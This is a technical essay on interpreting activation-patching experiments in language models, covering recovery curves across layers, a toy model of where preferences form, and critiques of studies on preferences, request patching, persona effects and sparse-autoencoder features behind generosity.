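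When they replaced both of the recipient's tasks with unrelated ones, the rate fell to about 31%. Replacing only one gave rates in between. The researchers conclude that the end-of-turn state has two parts. The first is positional and amounts to "choose whatever is in the second slot", which still works when the donor's tasks are absent. The second is task identity, which affects the choice only when the donor's preferred task is available. They attribute the other 53 percentage points to this second part. They present these results as tentative evidence that the model stores its choice at the end-of-turn token and that later layers read it from there.

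The positional part is the easier of the two to accept, but the experiment needs one more control. Patching in any state from another run might disturb the choice, and this could account for some of the 31%. Patching from donors that chose the same slot as the recipient would show how much.

The task-identity part is harder to interpret than its name suggests. In an order swap, a signal that encoded only the preferred task could cause a flip only in pairs where the order changed which task the model preferred. In all other pairs, the extra flips must come from something that links a task to a position, such as "the poem comes second", and this may be less usable by later layers when the recipient contains no poem.

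The 53-point difference between 84% and 31% is best read as the share of flips that depended on the tasks matching, whatever the reason. It doesn't measure the strength of a signal, because a positional signal could be present in many more than 31% of trials and still be too weak to overturn the new tasks' own margin.

The 84% and the 56.9% come from different samples. Both experiments patched all layers and used the same two tasks in donor and recipient, so the rates should agree if the 200 orderings were typical. In 95% of random draws of 200 from the larger set, the flip rate would be between about 50% and 64%, so chance does not explain the gap. Gilg and colleagues do not say how they chose the 200. If they picked pairs with clear preferences, we would expect a higher rate. The 84%, 75% and 31% can therefore be compared with each other, but not with the 56.9% or the layer-by-layer curve.

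### Reading a rise, a plateau and a fall

The two ends of a curve often follow from the architecture alone, so it helps to work them out before interpreting the middle:

| Position patched | At the input, before the first layer | After the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Every position | Full recovery | Full recovery |
| The only token that differs between the prompts | Full recovery | None |
| A shared token before the last position | None | None |
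| The last position, if both prompts end in the same token | None | Full recovery |

Replacing every position at the input turns the recipient prompt into the donor prompt, so full recovery there shows only that the code works. The same is true of replacing the last position after the last layer, so *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* leaves that layer out.

The end-of-turn token in Gemma belongs in the third row. Both prompts contain the same token there, so copying its activation at the input changes nothing. Copying it after the last layer also changes nothing, because no other token can attend to it by then. The curve therefore had to begin and end at zero. It could fall at layer 35 only because end-of-turn is not the last position, where recovery would have had to reach 100% by the final layer. The experimental findings are that the curve rose at all, and the layers at which it rose and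 fell.

#### Rises

After a patch at the output of layer 24, layer 25 still runs on the donor's state. Its feed-forward block uses only what is at the patched position, so by itself it would produce the same result as in the donor run, but its attention draws on the recipient's other tokens. A patch after layer 25 at the same position inserts a state computed with attention to the donor's tokens instead. A rise in the curve between the two layers therefore means that attention in layer 25 brought in information that differs between the prompts.

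So a rise marks the arrival of information, which need not be where the model forms its preference. Suppose descriptions of the two tasks and their order reached the end-of-turn token by layer 27, and feed-forward blocks compared them at layer 30. The curve would already be high at layer 27, because the donor's descriptions would lead the later blocks to the donor's choice. The curve would look the same if the model had made the comparison earlier, over the tokens of Task B, and attention had copied the finished choice to the end-of-turn token. (The low scores of early layers have several possible causes, which need a discussion of their own.)

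The more steeply the curve rises, the fewer layers it takes for the information to arrive. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, five layers accounted for 68% of the full recovery at the last token when the patch pushed the choice in one direction, and 62% in the other. By layer 27 of 36, recovery had reached 84% and 80%, respectively.

#### Plateaus

On a plateau, moving the patch one layer later barely changes its effect. The information the answer depends on is already present, and later layers can still use it. The layers along the plateau may only pass it along the residual stream, so a plateau seven layers long is not evidence that seven layers help compute the preference.

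A sweep can also miss computation that other methods detect. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) studies how Llama-3.1-8B switches between relying on its prompt and relying on its own knowledge. Patching the residual stream suggested that the switch was complete after layer 16. Other experiments found two things the sweep had not shown: the switch depends on attention in layers 13 to 16, and layer 24 suppresses one of the possible answers. The paper concludes that the sweep could identify only the latest layer at which the patch succeeds.

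At the last position, a plateau can run to the end of the network. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) covers models that know both an outdated and a newer answer to a question. In each model, the flip rate was nearly flat over the first 60% of the layers, then climbed to a peak within a narrow band. In Llama-3.1-8B, the plateau covered the last nine of the 32 layers (23 to 31, counting from zero), and the peak came at the last one. In Gemma, the flip rate at the end-of-turn token had returned to zero little more than halfway through the network. This difference doesn't show that the two models make decisions at different speeds, because the tokens are in different rows of the table above.

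The flip rate also does not show how a patch succeeds. In the smallest model in that study, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, patching made both the newer and the older answer more likely, but the newer one gained more. In the three larger models, the older answer became less likely.

#### Falls

The flip rate at a position before the last falls once later tokens have finished reading from it, even though the state there may hardly change. A probe can still read Gemma's preference at the end-of-turn token well past layer 35, but by then editing the state there no longer affects the choice.

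Gilg and colleagues write that the reading could happen anywhere from layer 28 to layer 34, and that the drop shows only that it is over by layer 35. The drop seems to support a narrower conclusion. If later tokens had finished reading by layer 30, a patch at layer 34 would have come too late, yet it flipped more than half of the choices. A patch at layer 35 flipped almost none. The main difference is that the layer 34 patch gives later tokens one more layer of attention in which to read the donor's state, so that layer must do much of the decisive reading, even if some happens earlier.

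The rise in flip rate at the end-of-turn token reflects the balance of two effects. Each time the patch moves one layer later, the copied state may contain more information, but later tokens have one fewer layer in which to read it. If some tokens began reading from end-of-turn before layer 28, the flip rate would understate how much information had arrived by that layer.

### Similar sweeps on questions with correct answers

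Researchers have run many more sweeps on questions with right and wrong answers than on preferences. These results help show what a state might contain at different points on a curve.

Wiegreffe and colleagues published an early example in 2024. Their two prompts asked the same multiple-choice question with the options in a different order, so that the right answer was A in one and B in the other. In Olmo 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers, patching the last token before layer 24 left the predicted letter unchanged, while patching it from layer 24 onward changed the prediction to the donor prompt's letter. This held for simple questions about colours and for HellaSwag, a harder benchmark in which the model picks the best continuation of a text, although layers 22 and 23 also had a small effect on HellaSwag.

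Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that layer 24 may encode the answer's position in the list and layer 29 the symbol at that position. When the options had unusual labels such as Q, Z, R and X, patching produced the donor's symbol reliably only from layer 29. Layer 29 was also the key layer when the donor used letters, the recipient used numbers, and the right answer stayed in the same position. The result from Gemma with renamed labels fits this account, since a state that encodes the position would still work after the labels change, provided later layers look up the label in the recipient's prompt.

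A patch can also transfer an answer that doesn't fit the new prompt. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025), Gupta, Yeung and colleagues took states from a question about a text's sentiment and copied them into a multiple-choice question on general knowledge, at the position where the model answers. Pythia-6.9B still replied with a letter from A to D when they patched an early layer, but when they patched a later one, it replied "positive" or "negative", which were not among the options.

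Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model first collects the permitted answers and then chooses among them. They base this on both patching and a trained readout, which translates the state at each layer into a prediction of the next word. The permitted answers filled the readout's top ranks at about the same layers where patching began to change the type of answer. Patching alone would not establish the conclusion, since the early patches could have failed because later attention brought in the recipient's question and overrode the donor's state.

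#### States that contain a question

Between the layers where the recipient's answer survives and those where the donor's takes over, a patch can produce an answer that belongs to neither run. Variengien and Winsor (2023), in *Look Before You Leap*, found such a stage when they gave models short stories with a question about each. Suppose the donor prompt asks for the city in a story set in Valencia, and the recipient prompt asks for the name of the main character in a story about Bob in Paris. Three answers are then of interest:

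| Answer | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Bob | The recipient's question and the recipient's story |
| Valencia | The donor's question and the donor's story |
| Paris | The donor's question and the recipient's story |

Variengien and Winsor patched the last token of Pythia-2.8b at each layer. Patches before layer 13 left the model's answer unchanged ("Bob" in this example), while patches after layer 27 mostly produced the donor's answer ("Valencia"). Patches at layers 15 and 16 made the model answer the donor's question from the recipient's story ("Paris"), as accurately as it answered ordinary questions, an effect they call request patching. The state at those layers contained the donor's question but not yet its answer, and later layers applied the question to the recipient's story. A score that compared only "Bob" with "Valencia" would not have shown this effect.

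The effect is widespread. Variengien and Winsor tested 18 models, from 125 million to 70 billion parameters, on 15 tasks that included translation, factual recall and code. They kept the 106 combinations of model and task in which the model was right more than 70% of the time. In 98 of these, a patch at the best layer gave the mixed answer at least 70% of the probability that a correct answer normally received. The patch also worked when the question came before the story in one prompt and after it in the other, so the state must reflect the question's meaning and not just its position. The main exceptions were large models that had to continue an abstract pattern.

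In Pythia-2.8b, the accuracy of the mixed answer jumped from zero to its normal level between layers 14 and 15. Variengien and Winsor suspect that the model had done much of the work of interpreting the question earlier, over the question's own tokens, and that attention then moved the result to the last position, so they do not believe that a single layer worked out the question. The division into stages also held only for whole layers; the attention heads that retrieved the answer varied with details such as the name of the city.

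A preference could pass through a similar stage, where the end-of-turn token at some layer contains a criterion, such as "choose the harmless task", but not yet a choice. Reversing the order of the tasks cannot reveal this, because the donor and the recipient share the criterion. A better test would give them different personas and different tasks. If the donor chose the second of its own tasks, but its criterion favoured the first of the recipient's, the patched model's answer would show whether the patch had transferred the criterion or the chosen slot.

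#### Moving control from one position to another

The earlier studies in this comparison patched one position, so they could only infer where its information came from. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, patched two positions layer by layer and compared the curves. They gave models arithmetic problems together with an answer from an outside source. For example, a calculator might report that 4 × 28 + 15 is 137, when it is 127. For the patching experiment, they used wrong answers that the model was already inclined to give, and selected 108 problems on which the model's behaviour differed between conditions.

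The donor run contained a different reported number. Kawada and Kellis copied its state into the recipient run, either at the reported number or at the position of the model's answer, and measured the margin between the wrong answer and the right one. In Llama-3.1-8B, patches at the reported number had the larger effect in early layers. This effect faded in later layers while the effect at the answer position grew. The two curves crossed at a depth of 25.25 of 32 layers (79%) in Llama-3.1-8B and near layer 29 of 36 (81%) in Qwen3-8B.

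The crossing summarizes a gradual change, which in Llama happened mainly over layers 20 to 28. Blocking attention to the reported number in those layers moved the log-probability of the wrong answer by 1.43, compared with 0.005 for blocking attention to random words in the question. This is good evidence that attention in that range moves the number's influence to later tokens. Blocking layers 20 to 28 in Qwen changed the log-probability in the wrong direction, so comparisons between models should use depth as a percentage rather than layer number.

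Patches at the answer position made the right answer overtake the wrong one in only 19% of problems at any layer. The donor runs probably limited this figure. The model was inclined towards these wrong answers even when nobody suggested them, so it would often have favoured the wrong answer in the donor run as well. In those cases, even a perfect copy of the donor's state would not flip the answer.

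The original position mattered much less when the prompt contained copies of the suggested answer. In problems with systems of linear equations, the answer was a long string that the model copied piece by piece. Blocking attention to its first appearance removed only 2.5% of its influence in Llama and 24% in Qwen, since the model could still attend to the later copies. A preference could also be copied across positions, for example at the end of Task B and again at the end-of-turn token, so patching only one of them might fail.

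Patching a second position layer by layer would also test the account of Gemma's end-of-turn token. If later tokens carry the choice from around layer 35, patches at the position where the model answers should start working at about the layer where patches at the end-of-turn token stop working. If patches at the answer position worked much earlier, the choice would have to be coming from somewhere besides the end-of-turn token as well.

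## Why early layers often recover little of a preference

Patching early layers near the end of a prompt usually has almost no effect on the model's choice. In Gemma-3-27B, Gilg and colleagues flipped almost no choices when they patched the end-of-turn token at layer 24 or below. A low score can arise in at least four ways, and only one of them depends on how far the model has got in comparing the options, so the score alone doesn't show that the model has no preference in its early layers.

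### Four ways to get a low score

The simplest reason is that the patch changed nothing, as happens at the input when both prompts have the same token at the patched position. The two states can stay identical well beyond the first layer. A token's state doesn't depend on later text, so "bank" has the same state at every layer in "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing". *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) gives this pair as an example of matched sentences, but patching "bank" between them could never change anything. The sentences it lists for its patching experiment mostly differ before the ambiguous word, as in "The steep bank holds the water" and "The local bank holds my money".

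A low score can also mean that attention has not yet moved the relevant information about the options to the patched position. By layer 5, the end-of-turn state may contain information about a few words from the two tasks, so it differs slightly between the prompts, but the information that decides the choice may still be at the tasks' own tokens. The patch then copies a real difference that doesn't affect the answer.

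In other cases the model has not yet made the comparison, and the patch supplies only part of what the comparison needs. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. If the recipient prompt consists of two random words, restoring either "Nobel" or "Peace" alone does nothing. Restoring the neuron brings back "Prize", because its value in the donor run already reflects both words. A patch made before the comparison can still work if the copied state contains everything later layers need to complete it.

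Finally, later layers may undo a patch that initially worked. The recipient's tasks are still in the prompt, so later layers can read them again through attention and rebuild the recipient's answer from the unpatched positions. Something similar happens when researchers remove a component. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which other parts of the network made up for about 70% of a removed component's effect, so removing it led to an underestimate of its importance.

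### A toy model

A small invented model shows how much depends on position. It has 30 layers, and each task in its prompt is a single token. From the first layer on, that token contains a number for how attractive the task is: 3 for the poem and 1 for the equation. At layer 10, an attention head writes the difference between the two values to a middle token, such as end-of-turn. At layer 20, another head copies this difference to the last token, where it becomes the margin for "B" over "A":

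$$m = v_B - v_A.$$

The recipient prompt lists the poem first, so its margin is 1 − 3 = −2 and the model answers "A". The donor prompt lists the poem second, which gives a margin of +2 and the answer "B". The table shows the recovery score for patches at three depths.

| Position patched | After layer 5 | After layer 15 | After layer 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both task tokens | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle token | 0 | 1 | 0 |
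| Last token | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Patching early layers recovers nothing at the middle and last tokens, but patching the task tokens at layer 5 recovers the whole preference because everything the model needs for its choice is already there. By layer 15, patching the task tokens is useless because the head at layer 10 has already read them. A researcher who patched only the last token across layers would conclude that the preference forms at layer 20, ten layers after the model compares the options.

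The scores change again if the researcher patches one task at a time. After layer 5, copying only Task B's token from the donor gives the recipient two poems, each with a value of 3, so the margin is zero and the recovery score is 0.5. Copying only Task A's token gives two equations and another tie. Neither patch flips the choice alone, but copying both tokens does.

This problem goes away if the prompts differ in only one task. Suppose Task A is the poem in both prompts, and Task B changes from the equation to a task with a value of 5. The donor's margin is again +2, but copying Task B's token alone now recovers all of it. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small differences between prompts partly because restoring behaviour with a single patch tends to be an insensitive test. Wiegreffe and colleagues note that patching one state at a time assumes that states can be studied in isolation. Researchers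 make this assumption because testing every combination would take too much computing.

#### When later layers rebuild the answer

Suppose now that the head at layer 10 delivers only half the difference to the middle token, and a second head delivers the other half at layer 18. The unpatched margins are still −2 and +2. A patch to the middle token after layer 15 now brings +1 from the donor, but the head at layer 18 then reads the recipient's tasks and adds −1. This rebuilding leaves a tie, whereas the same patch recovered the full difference when the head at layer 10 delivered all of it.

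Patching in the donor's states at one layer and every layer after it can recover the preference, but this does not show that the information was present at the starting layer. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026) describes a patch of this kind, intended to stop later layers from suppressing the signal. In the toy model, it restores the full margin of +2 even when it starts at layer 5, where the donor's middle token contains nothing about the tasks, because it also brings in the donor's states from layer 18 onward.

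A better test removes the recipient's preference without supplying the donor's. The researcher can run a third prompt that lists the same task twice, so its two options have equal values. The activations at its task tokens are then copied into the recipient at every layer from the starting point onward. The table shows the margin with and without a donor patch to the middle token.

| Intervention | Starting after layer 5 | Starting after layer 15 |
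|---|---|---|
| Middle token from the donor, at one layer | −2 | 0 |
| Middle token from the donor, at all later layers | +2 | +2 |
| Neutral task tokens only | 0 | −1 |
| Neutral task tokens, and the middle token from the donor at one layer | 0 | +1 |

Comparing the last two rows shows that adding the donor's middle token makes no difference at layer 5, so that state contained nothing useful. At layer 15, adding it moves the margin from −1 to +1 and changes the answer, so the state did contain a preference, and later layers had been cancelling it.

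### Early patches that fail

Some experiments seem to support the idea that early layers contribute little. In *Represented but Ignored*, Peng and Nuchged (2026) studied language models that accept speech. They used pairs of recordings with the same words but different tones of voice, such as a question and a statement, or a happy and a sad reading. They copied the state at the answer position from one run (the donor) into the other and measured how much the log-odds shifted towards the donor's tone.

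In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which has 28 layers, patching at layer 26 moved the log-odds by 1.15 for questions and statements, 3.23 for happy and sad speech, and 3.37 for neutral and angry speech. The change at layer 1 was 0.00. In Phi-4-multimodal, the shifts were 0.54 to 1.69 at layer 25 and about zero at layer 1.

The zero at layer 1 doesn't show whether the model had information on tone by then. In Qwen2.5-Omni, a simple classifier identified which of four emotions a speaker expressed from the audio states that enter the language model, with at least 79% accuracy on two collections of recordings. That information was at the audio positions, which a patch at the answer position did not change.

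Peng and Nuchged use the layer 1 patch as a control, to show that swapping states does not by itself change the answer. This control is weak because both runs have the same token at the answer position, so the two states must still be very similar at layer 1 and the swap changes almost nothing. Patching layer 26 with a state from an unrelated recording would be a much harder test.

Their other control replaces the states at all positions at the late layer. This should reproduce the donor's answer, so the shifts in the two directions should be equal and opposite. In Phi-4, however, both were positive, at +3.19 for questions and +1.65 for statements. Peng and Nuchged say they would expect inconsistent shifts when a patch replaces so many states, but a complete replacement would not produce them in a standard transformer. Perhaps recordings of different lengths did not line up, so the patch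 mixed two inputs instead of exchanging them.

Scott and colleagues swapped the state of an ambiguous word between two sentences and counted how many of the ten most probable next words matched those of the donor sentence. The number of matches rose with depth in three text models (GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B).

| Layers | Share of the top ten words that matched the donor's |
|---|---|
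| Early | 0.23 to 0.41 |
| Middle | 0.56 to 0.79 |
| Late | 0.93 to 0.97 |

The early-layer figures may only be a baseline. Scott and colleagues accepted any pair whose top ten words overlapped by less than 0.4 before patching, so an early overlap of 0.3 could mean that the patch did nothing. Their second measure also suggests that patching early layers has little effect. It divides the patched prediction's distance from the recipient's original prediction by its distance from the donor's, so a patch with no effect scores zero. In GPT-2 and Llama, the median score in early layers was between 0.04 and 0.14.

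The late figures are also unsurprising. A patch in the last layers can affect only the prediction at the same position, so an overlap near 1 implies that Scott and colleagues read the prediction at the ambiguous word itself. For their purposes, this was the last position, where a patch at the end is guaranteed to have its full effect. The experiment's new finding is that much of the rise had happened by the middle layers. Until then, the words that settle the meaning, such as "steep" or "local", had at least part of their effect through other positions, which Scott and colleagues did not patch.

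### Early patches that succeed

*Where's the Plan?*, the study of rhyming couplets, tests patches to the word that sets the rhyme and to the line break after it. Its examples of successful patches come mostly from the first few layers. When the researchers copied "night" over "dark" at layer 0, the model's next line ended in "light". Copying "joy" over "bliss" worked at layer 1, as did copying "pain" over "grief" at layer 2.

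In Gemma-3-27B, patching the rhyme word remained highly effective until about layer 30, where its effect dropped sharply and patching the line break became effective instead. The researchers report no such drop in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B. The effect was specific to the donor's word, since replacing the state with zeros or with a state from a sentence about the weather hardly ever produced the donor's rhyme.

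These results show that early layers can recover something, but they reveal little about planning, because copying the layer 0 activation for "night" over the one for "dark" is nearly the same as editing the prompt. An early failure at a token that is the same in both prompts is equally uninformative.

The same study also patched each position at all layers at once. Doing this at the rhyme word amounts to running the donor prompt, so the result is a ceiling for the other patches. In Gemma-3-27B the ceiling was 85%, and the line break's best single-layer rate, 63%, was about three quarters of that. In Qwen3-1.7B the ceiling was only 15%. So small a model may just seldom find a suitable rhyme, which would leave little for a patch to recover at any layer. All these rates come from five pairs of prompts, with 20 samples for each.

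Patching the line break at all layers produced the donor's rhyme in 67% of samples in Gemma-3-27B, and in no more than 7% in the other 13 models. So later layers overwriting the donor state at the line break can't explain the low scores in those 13 models. The rhyme must have reached the later tokens from somewhere else, most likely the word itself.

*Spontaneous Context Restoration* (Garg and Beck, 2026) comes closest to testing the toy model's pattern directly. Garg and Beck damaged parts of a prompt, for example by replacing words or scrambling their spelling, and studied how models still reached the right answer. In the patching experiment, they restored undamaged states at one group of positions at a time and measured the change in the right answer's logit.

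Garg and Beck trained a small 10-layer transformer on number sequences. At layer 0, restoring a damaged position had about 20 times the effect of patching an undamaged one. By layers 3 and 4 the pattern had reversed, and in late layers nearly all of the effect was at the last position. The effect moved the same way in five pretrained models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, at depths that varied with the task. Garg and Beck averaged the size of each change, ignoring its direction, so their figures show where a patch matters but not how much of the right answer it restores. Still, as in the toy model, the effect starts at the tokens that differ, moves to tokens that don't, and ends where the model answers.

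### A test case: gendered phrasing

A result in *It's How You Ask* (Van Koevering and Field, 2026) seems to place a model's sensitivity to its user in the very first layers. Van Koevering and Field had GPT-4 rewrite real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters in two styles. One used more of the features linguists associate with women's writing, such as "maybe", "isn't it?" and "we", and the other was more direct. Several models gave less formal and more readable replies to requests in the first style.

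To find the layers responsible, Van Koevering and Field patched Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 1,034 pairs of prompts, copying states from the direct version of each prompt into the other version. The average effect was largest in layers 0 to 7, at 6.4 to 6.6, and fell to 5.9 at layer 15 and 5.4 at layer 22. They concluded that the early layers make the strongest causal contributions.

The two prompts made the same request in different words, so the contrast was already in the input text. Patching here is like patching the task tokens in the toy model, where early patches have the greatest effect. We should therefore expect a large effect from early patches, and it would not show that the model had computed by layer 7 how formal its reply should be.

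The measure is a bigger problem. Van Koevering and Field used KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions over the next word. If $P$ is the distribution after the patch and $Q$ the one before it, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P_i \ln \frac{P_i}{Q_i}.$$

This measure is zero when the patch changes nothing and grows with any change. Unlike a recovery score, it has no target answer, so the two can differ widely. Suppose, as an invented example, that the donor prompt gives "A" a probability of 0.10 and "B" 0.80, and a researcher tries two patches on a recipient that favours "A".

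| Run | "A" | "B" | Other words | KL divergence | Recovery score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient, unpatched | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Patch that transfers the preference | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 1.46 | 1 |
| Patch that damages the output | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.91 | 1.80 | 0 |

The damaging patch leaves "A" eight times as probable as "B", as it was before, yet it has the higher KL divergence. Ranking layers by KL divergence could therefore put the most disruptive layer above the most relevant one.

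The very large KL divergence of 6.5 gives some reason to suspect disruption. The divergence would be that large if the patched model put all its probability on a word that had a probability of about 0.15% before patching. Two polite requests for the same email should not usually lead to such different opening words. If the average patch produced a larger divergence than the one between the two unpatched prompts, it would be doing something other than transferring the donor's style.

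Differences in prompt length may explain the size of the effect. A request for a visa letter begins "Could you possibly help us out by drafting" in one version and "Write a cover letter" in the other, so their words do not line up. Copying states position by position at layer 0 would therefore be much like scrambling the request. If the prompts did line up and the patch covered every position, the curve would be flat. The actual curve is close to flat, with an effect at layer 22 only 17% smaller than at layer 0.

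The exact order of the early layers is even less informative, because the averages for the top five differ by at most 0.18 and each has a standard error of about 0.11 from variation between prompts.

A fairer test would use prompt pairs of equal length that differ in a word or two. After each patch, the model would write its full reply, and the researcher would measure how much of the difference in formality or readability the patch had restored. Van Koevering and Field's behavioural finding concerns these properties of whole replies, and a change in the first word is a poor substitute for them. The current patching result shows that changing early states changes the output a great deal, but not where the model uses the style of the prompt to set the style of its reply.

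### Telling the reasons apart

The extra patches are worth running only if the original position recovers something in later layers. A curve that stays near zero at all depths is harder to explain. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) reports one for LLaMA-2 13B, where single-layer patches averaged about zero in early, middle and late layers. The information might have been spread over many states, or the patches might have been applied in the wrong place. To find out, the researchers suggest tests such as patching several consecutive layers together.

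In the same study, StableLM-2 showed full recovery at every layer and scored 1.38 on control questions. The researchers attribute these results to faulty patching code. They are probably right, but full recovery at the first layer doesn't prove it, because correctly patching every position, or the only token that differs, would also produce full recovery there.

Patching more positions can matter as much as patching more layers. Laubrock swapped states between two versions of OLMo 2, one from before and one from after training to follow instructions. Replacing the states at every position in layer 6 moved the earlier version's score on one measure from −0.12 to −0.48, close to the later version's −0.50, so almost the whole difference was already present at that layer. Patching any single group of positions recovered much less. The instruction before the text accounted for only 34 to 48% of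 the difference at layers 6 to 10, and the positions after the text accounted for about as much. The text's own positions transferred nothing at any of the 12 layers tested.

To follow up on Gemma's end-of-turn token, the obvious next step is to patch the tokens of the two tasks in layers up to 24. The prompts should differ in a single word rather than in task order, so that their tokens line up. It also makes sense to measure the distance between the donor's and recipient's states before patching. This takes almost no compute, and if the distance is zero, patching can't change the output.

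| Reason for the low early score | Extra patch | Result that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The patched token is identical in both prompts, so nothing changed | The tokens that differ, at the same layer | High recovery there, while the two states at the original position are equal or nearly so |
| Attention has not yet brought the options to the patched position | The task tokens and the original position, each at every layer | Recovery falls at the task tokens as it rises at the original position |
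| The model has not yet compared the options | Each task's tokens separately, then both together | Neither task flips the choice alone, but both together do |
| Later layers rebuild the recipient's answer from unpatched positions | The original position again, with the task tokens replaced from that layer on by those of a prompt that lists one task twice | The margin moves further towards the donor's answer than it does when only the task tokens are replaced |

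## Patching single heads, feed-forward blocks and features

Most of the patches described so far replaced the whole residual stream at one or more positions. Researchers can also patch a single attention head, feed-forward block or feature. This can show which part of a layer affects a choice, but the scores are usually much lower than for whole states and easier to misread.

### A component carries only what it adds

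Copying the state after layer 30 transfers everything added up to that point, while copying the output of one head in that layer transfers only what that head added.

Suppose ten heads affect a choice, and each adds 0.2 to the margin in the donor run and subtracts 0.2 in the recipient run. The margins are +2 and −2. Copying one head moves the recipient's margin to −1.6, which is a recovery score of 0.4/4 = 0.1. Copying five heads gives a tie, and copying a sixth flips the answer. A researcher who patched one head at a time and counted flips would see no flips, although copying the state after the last of these heads would recover the whole preference.

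Something similar happens in GPT-2 small when it completes sentences like the one about John and Mary. To find the right name, the model uses information about whether the repeated name came first or second. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, looked for this information at the last token. At each place they trained a single direction, replaced only the activation's value along that direction, and counted how often the answer changed as predicted. The success rate was about 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 48% in the output of that layer's attention, but 0% for each of the layer's heads alone. For the two most important heads together, it was below 20%. Some of the zeros may arise because this measure counts only changed answers, and a head can shift the margin between the two names considerably without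 changing the answer.

In the example with ten heads, the individual scores at least add up to the score for the whole state. They stop doing so if a later block responds only when enough heads are active. Suppose each head is active in the donor run and inactive in the recipient run, and the margin is +2 if at least $k$ heads are active and −2 otherwise. Copying all ten always recovers everything, but the scores for single heads depend on $k$:

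| Active heads required ($k$) | Restore one head in the recipient run | Disrupt one head in the donor run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full effect | No effect |
| 6 | No effect | No effect |
| 10 | No effect | Full effect |

The first and last rows are the OR and AND cases again, with ten components instead of two. When $k$ is 1, the ten recovery scores add up to 10, so they don't divide the credit among the components. The middle row is worse for the researcher, because patching any single head has no effect in either direction. The researcher would have to patch heads in groups to see that they matter.

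### Persona information in early feed-forward blocks

A component can affect the answer directly, because its output is part of the final sum, or indirectly, by changing what later layers compute. Poonia and Jain (2025), in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, separated the two effects in Llama 3.2 1B Instruct. They gave the model an identity in the system prompt, such as "good student" or "Asian student", and had it answer multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark. The system prompts differed from each other in only one token.

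On average, the probability of the right answer was only 0.0027 lower for negative identities, such as a bad student, than for positive ones. For the patching experiment, Poonia and Jain took ten pairs of identities and kept the questions that the model answered correctly under one identity and wrongly under the other. They copied the output of one block at a time from the correct run into the wrong one and measured how much the right answer's logit rose relative to the average logit of the four options.

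Feed-forward blocks in layers 1 to 3 and attention in layers 9 to 11 had the largest effects. In the first feed-forward block, patching the identity token alone worked nearly as well as patching every position. Only feed-forward blocks near the end of the network had any direct effect, so the early blocks must have worked through later layers. Patching the early blocks also changed how much certain middle-layer heads attended to the identity token. These results fit a simple account in which an early block expands the identity token into a richer description, and attention later carries that description to the answer.

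Poonia and Jain conclude that early feed-forward blocks process meaning as well as syntax, but their result supports a weaker claim. The prompts differed only in the identity word, so any output specific to that word could have produced the patch's effect, even if it recorded only which word was there. The patch does show that later layers use the block's output, because the recipient's original word vector was still in the residual stream and did not cancel the effect.

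Since identity changes the average probability so little, the selected questions, on which it does change the answer, were probably also ones where two options were nearly tied. They were factual questions, so the experiment locates a persona's influence on factual answers, which may not follow the same route as its influence on preferences.

### Features that change how much a model gives away

A single head or feed-forward block usually contributes to many properties at once. A sparse autoencoder is a tool for separating them. It is a small network, trained on a model's activations, that rewrites each state as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. Leaving out a constant term,

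$$h \approx \sum_i f_i(h)\, d_i,$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $f_i(h) \ge 0$ is its strength. For any one token, nearly all the strengths are zero. The training rewards an accurate reconstruction from few features, without specifying what the features should mean. Researchers work that out afterwards, for example from the texts that activate a feature or the words it makes more likely. Patching feature $i$ adds

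$$\left(f_i^{\text{donor}} - f_i^{\text{recipient}}\right) d_i$$

to the recipient's state and leaves the rest alone.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, applied this to generosity. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct play the Dictator Game, in which one player decides how much of $100 to give to an anonymous second player. They calculated the average gift from the probabilities of the ten most likely next tokens. The average gift was 46.4% of the money under a neutral prompt, 49.1% when the model was prompted as a "generous decision maker" and 22.1% when it was prompted as a "selfish" one.

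To find features behind this difference, the researchers subtracted the state under the selfish prompt from the state under the generous one, at the prompt's last token, and measured how far the result pointed along each feature's direction:

$$A_i = \left(h_{\text{generous}} - h_{\text{selfish}}\right) \cdot d_i.$$

They repeated this with eight variants of the prompts, which changed the sum of money, the wording of the task or the adjectives. They kept features that scored high with the same sign every time, and selected the top 2,048, or 0.024% of the features in the model's 32 layers. Most of these were in the middle layers, with a peak near layer 20.

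They then sorted the features by the kinds of question that activate them. "System 1" features, named after psychology's term for fast, intuitive thinking, were relatively more active on benchmarks about sentiment, stereotypes and common misconceptions. "System 2" features were relatively more active on arithmetic, logic puzzles and other questions that take several steps. They found 327 System 1 features and 328 System 2 features, and the rest were mixed or too rarely active to classify.

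The main experiment kept the generous prompt and gave selected features the values they had under the selfish one. The last column of the table shows each effect divided by the 27-point difference between the two unpatched prompts.

| Features patched | Fall in giving (percentage points) | Share of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| System 2 | 10.3 | 38% |
| System 1 | 1.0 | 4% |
| Random unclassified features, same number | 0.6 | 2% |

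The reverse patch, from generous to selfish, gave similar results in the opposite direction. Patching both classified groups together had nearly the same effect as patching all 2,048 features.

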